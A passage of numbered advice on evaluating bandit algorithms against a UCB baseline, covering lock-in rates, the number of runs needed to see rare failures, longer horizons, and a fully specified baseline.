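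4. Report the share of locked-in runs next to mean regret, with the definition and the number of runs. A simple definition is that the best arm gets no pulls in the second half. If none of 30 runs lock in, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. In the two-armed example with a gap of 0.5, the lock-in rate is at most about 1.6% for a constant of 2 and 0.3% for 2.5. Even at these upper limits, it takes about 180 and 960 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a single case. Simulated UCB runs cost almost nothing, so the baseline can easily have 10,000.

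5. Repeat the test at a longer horizon, ideally ten times as long. Run it once with the old coefficient and once after tuning again, because the difference between the two shows how much the first result depended on the length. If the new method is a language model and each round costs money, a rough calculation can replace the long run. Each locked-in run loses about one gap per extra round if the model never returns. A method that locks in 60% of the time at a gap of 0.2 would then lose about 540 more over another 4,500 rounds.

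6. Write the baseline down completely. For this example, the line could read: "UCB with bonus $1/\sqrt N$ on rewards in [0, 1], a constant coefficient of 2 worst-case widths; 500 rounds; 10,000 runs; best of six coefficients on separate tuning problems." The phrase "UCB with c = 1" is not enough. It describes the baselines of both Krishnamurthy and colleagues and Choi and colleagues, but at round 100 their coefficients would be 2.0 and 4.3.
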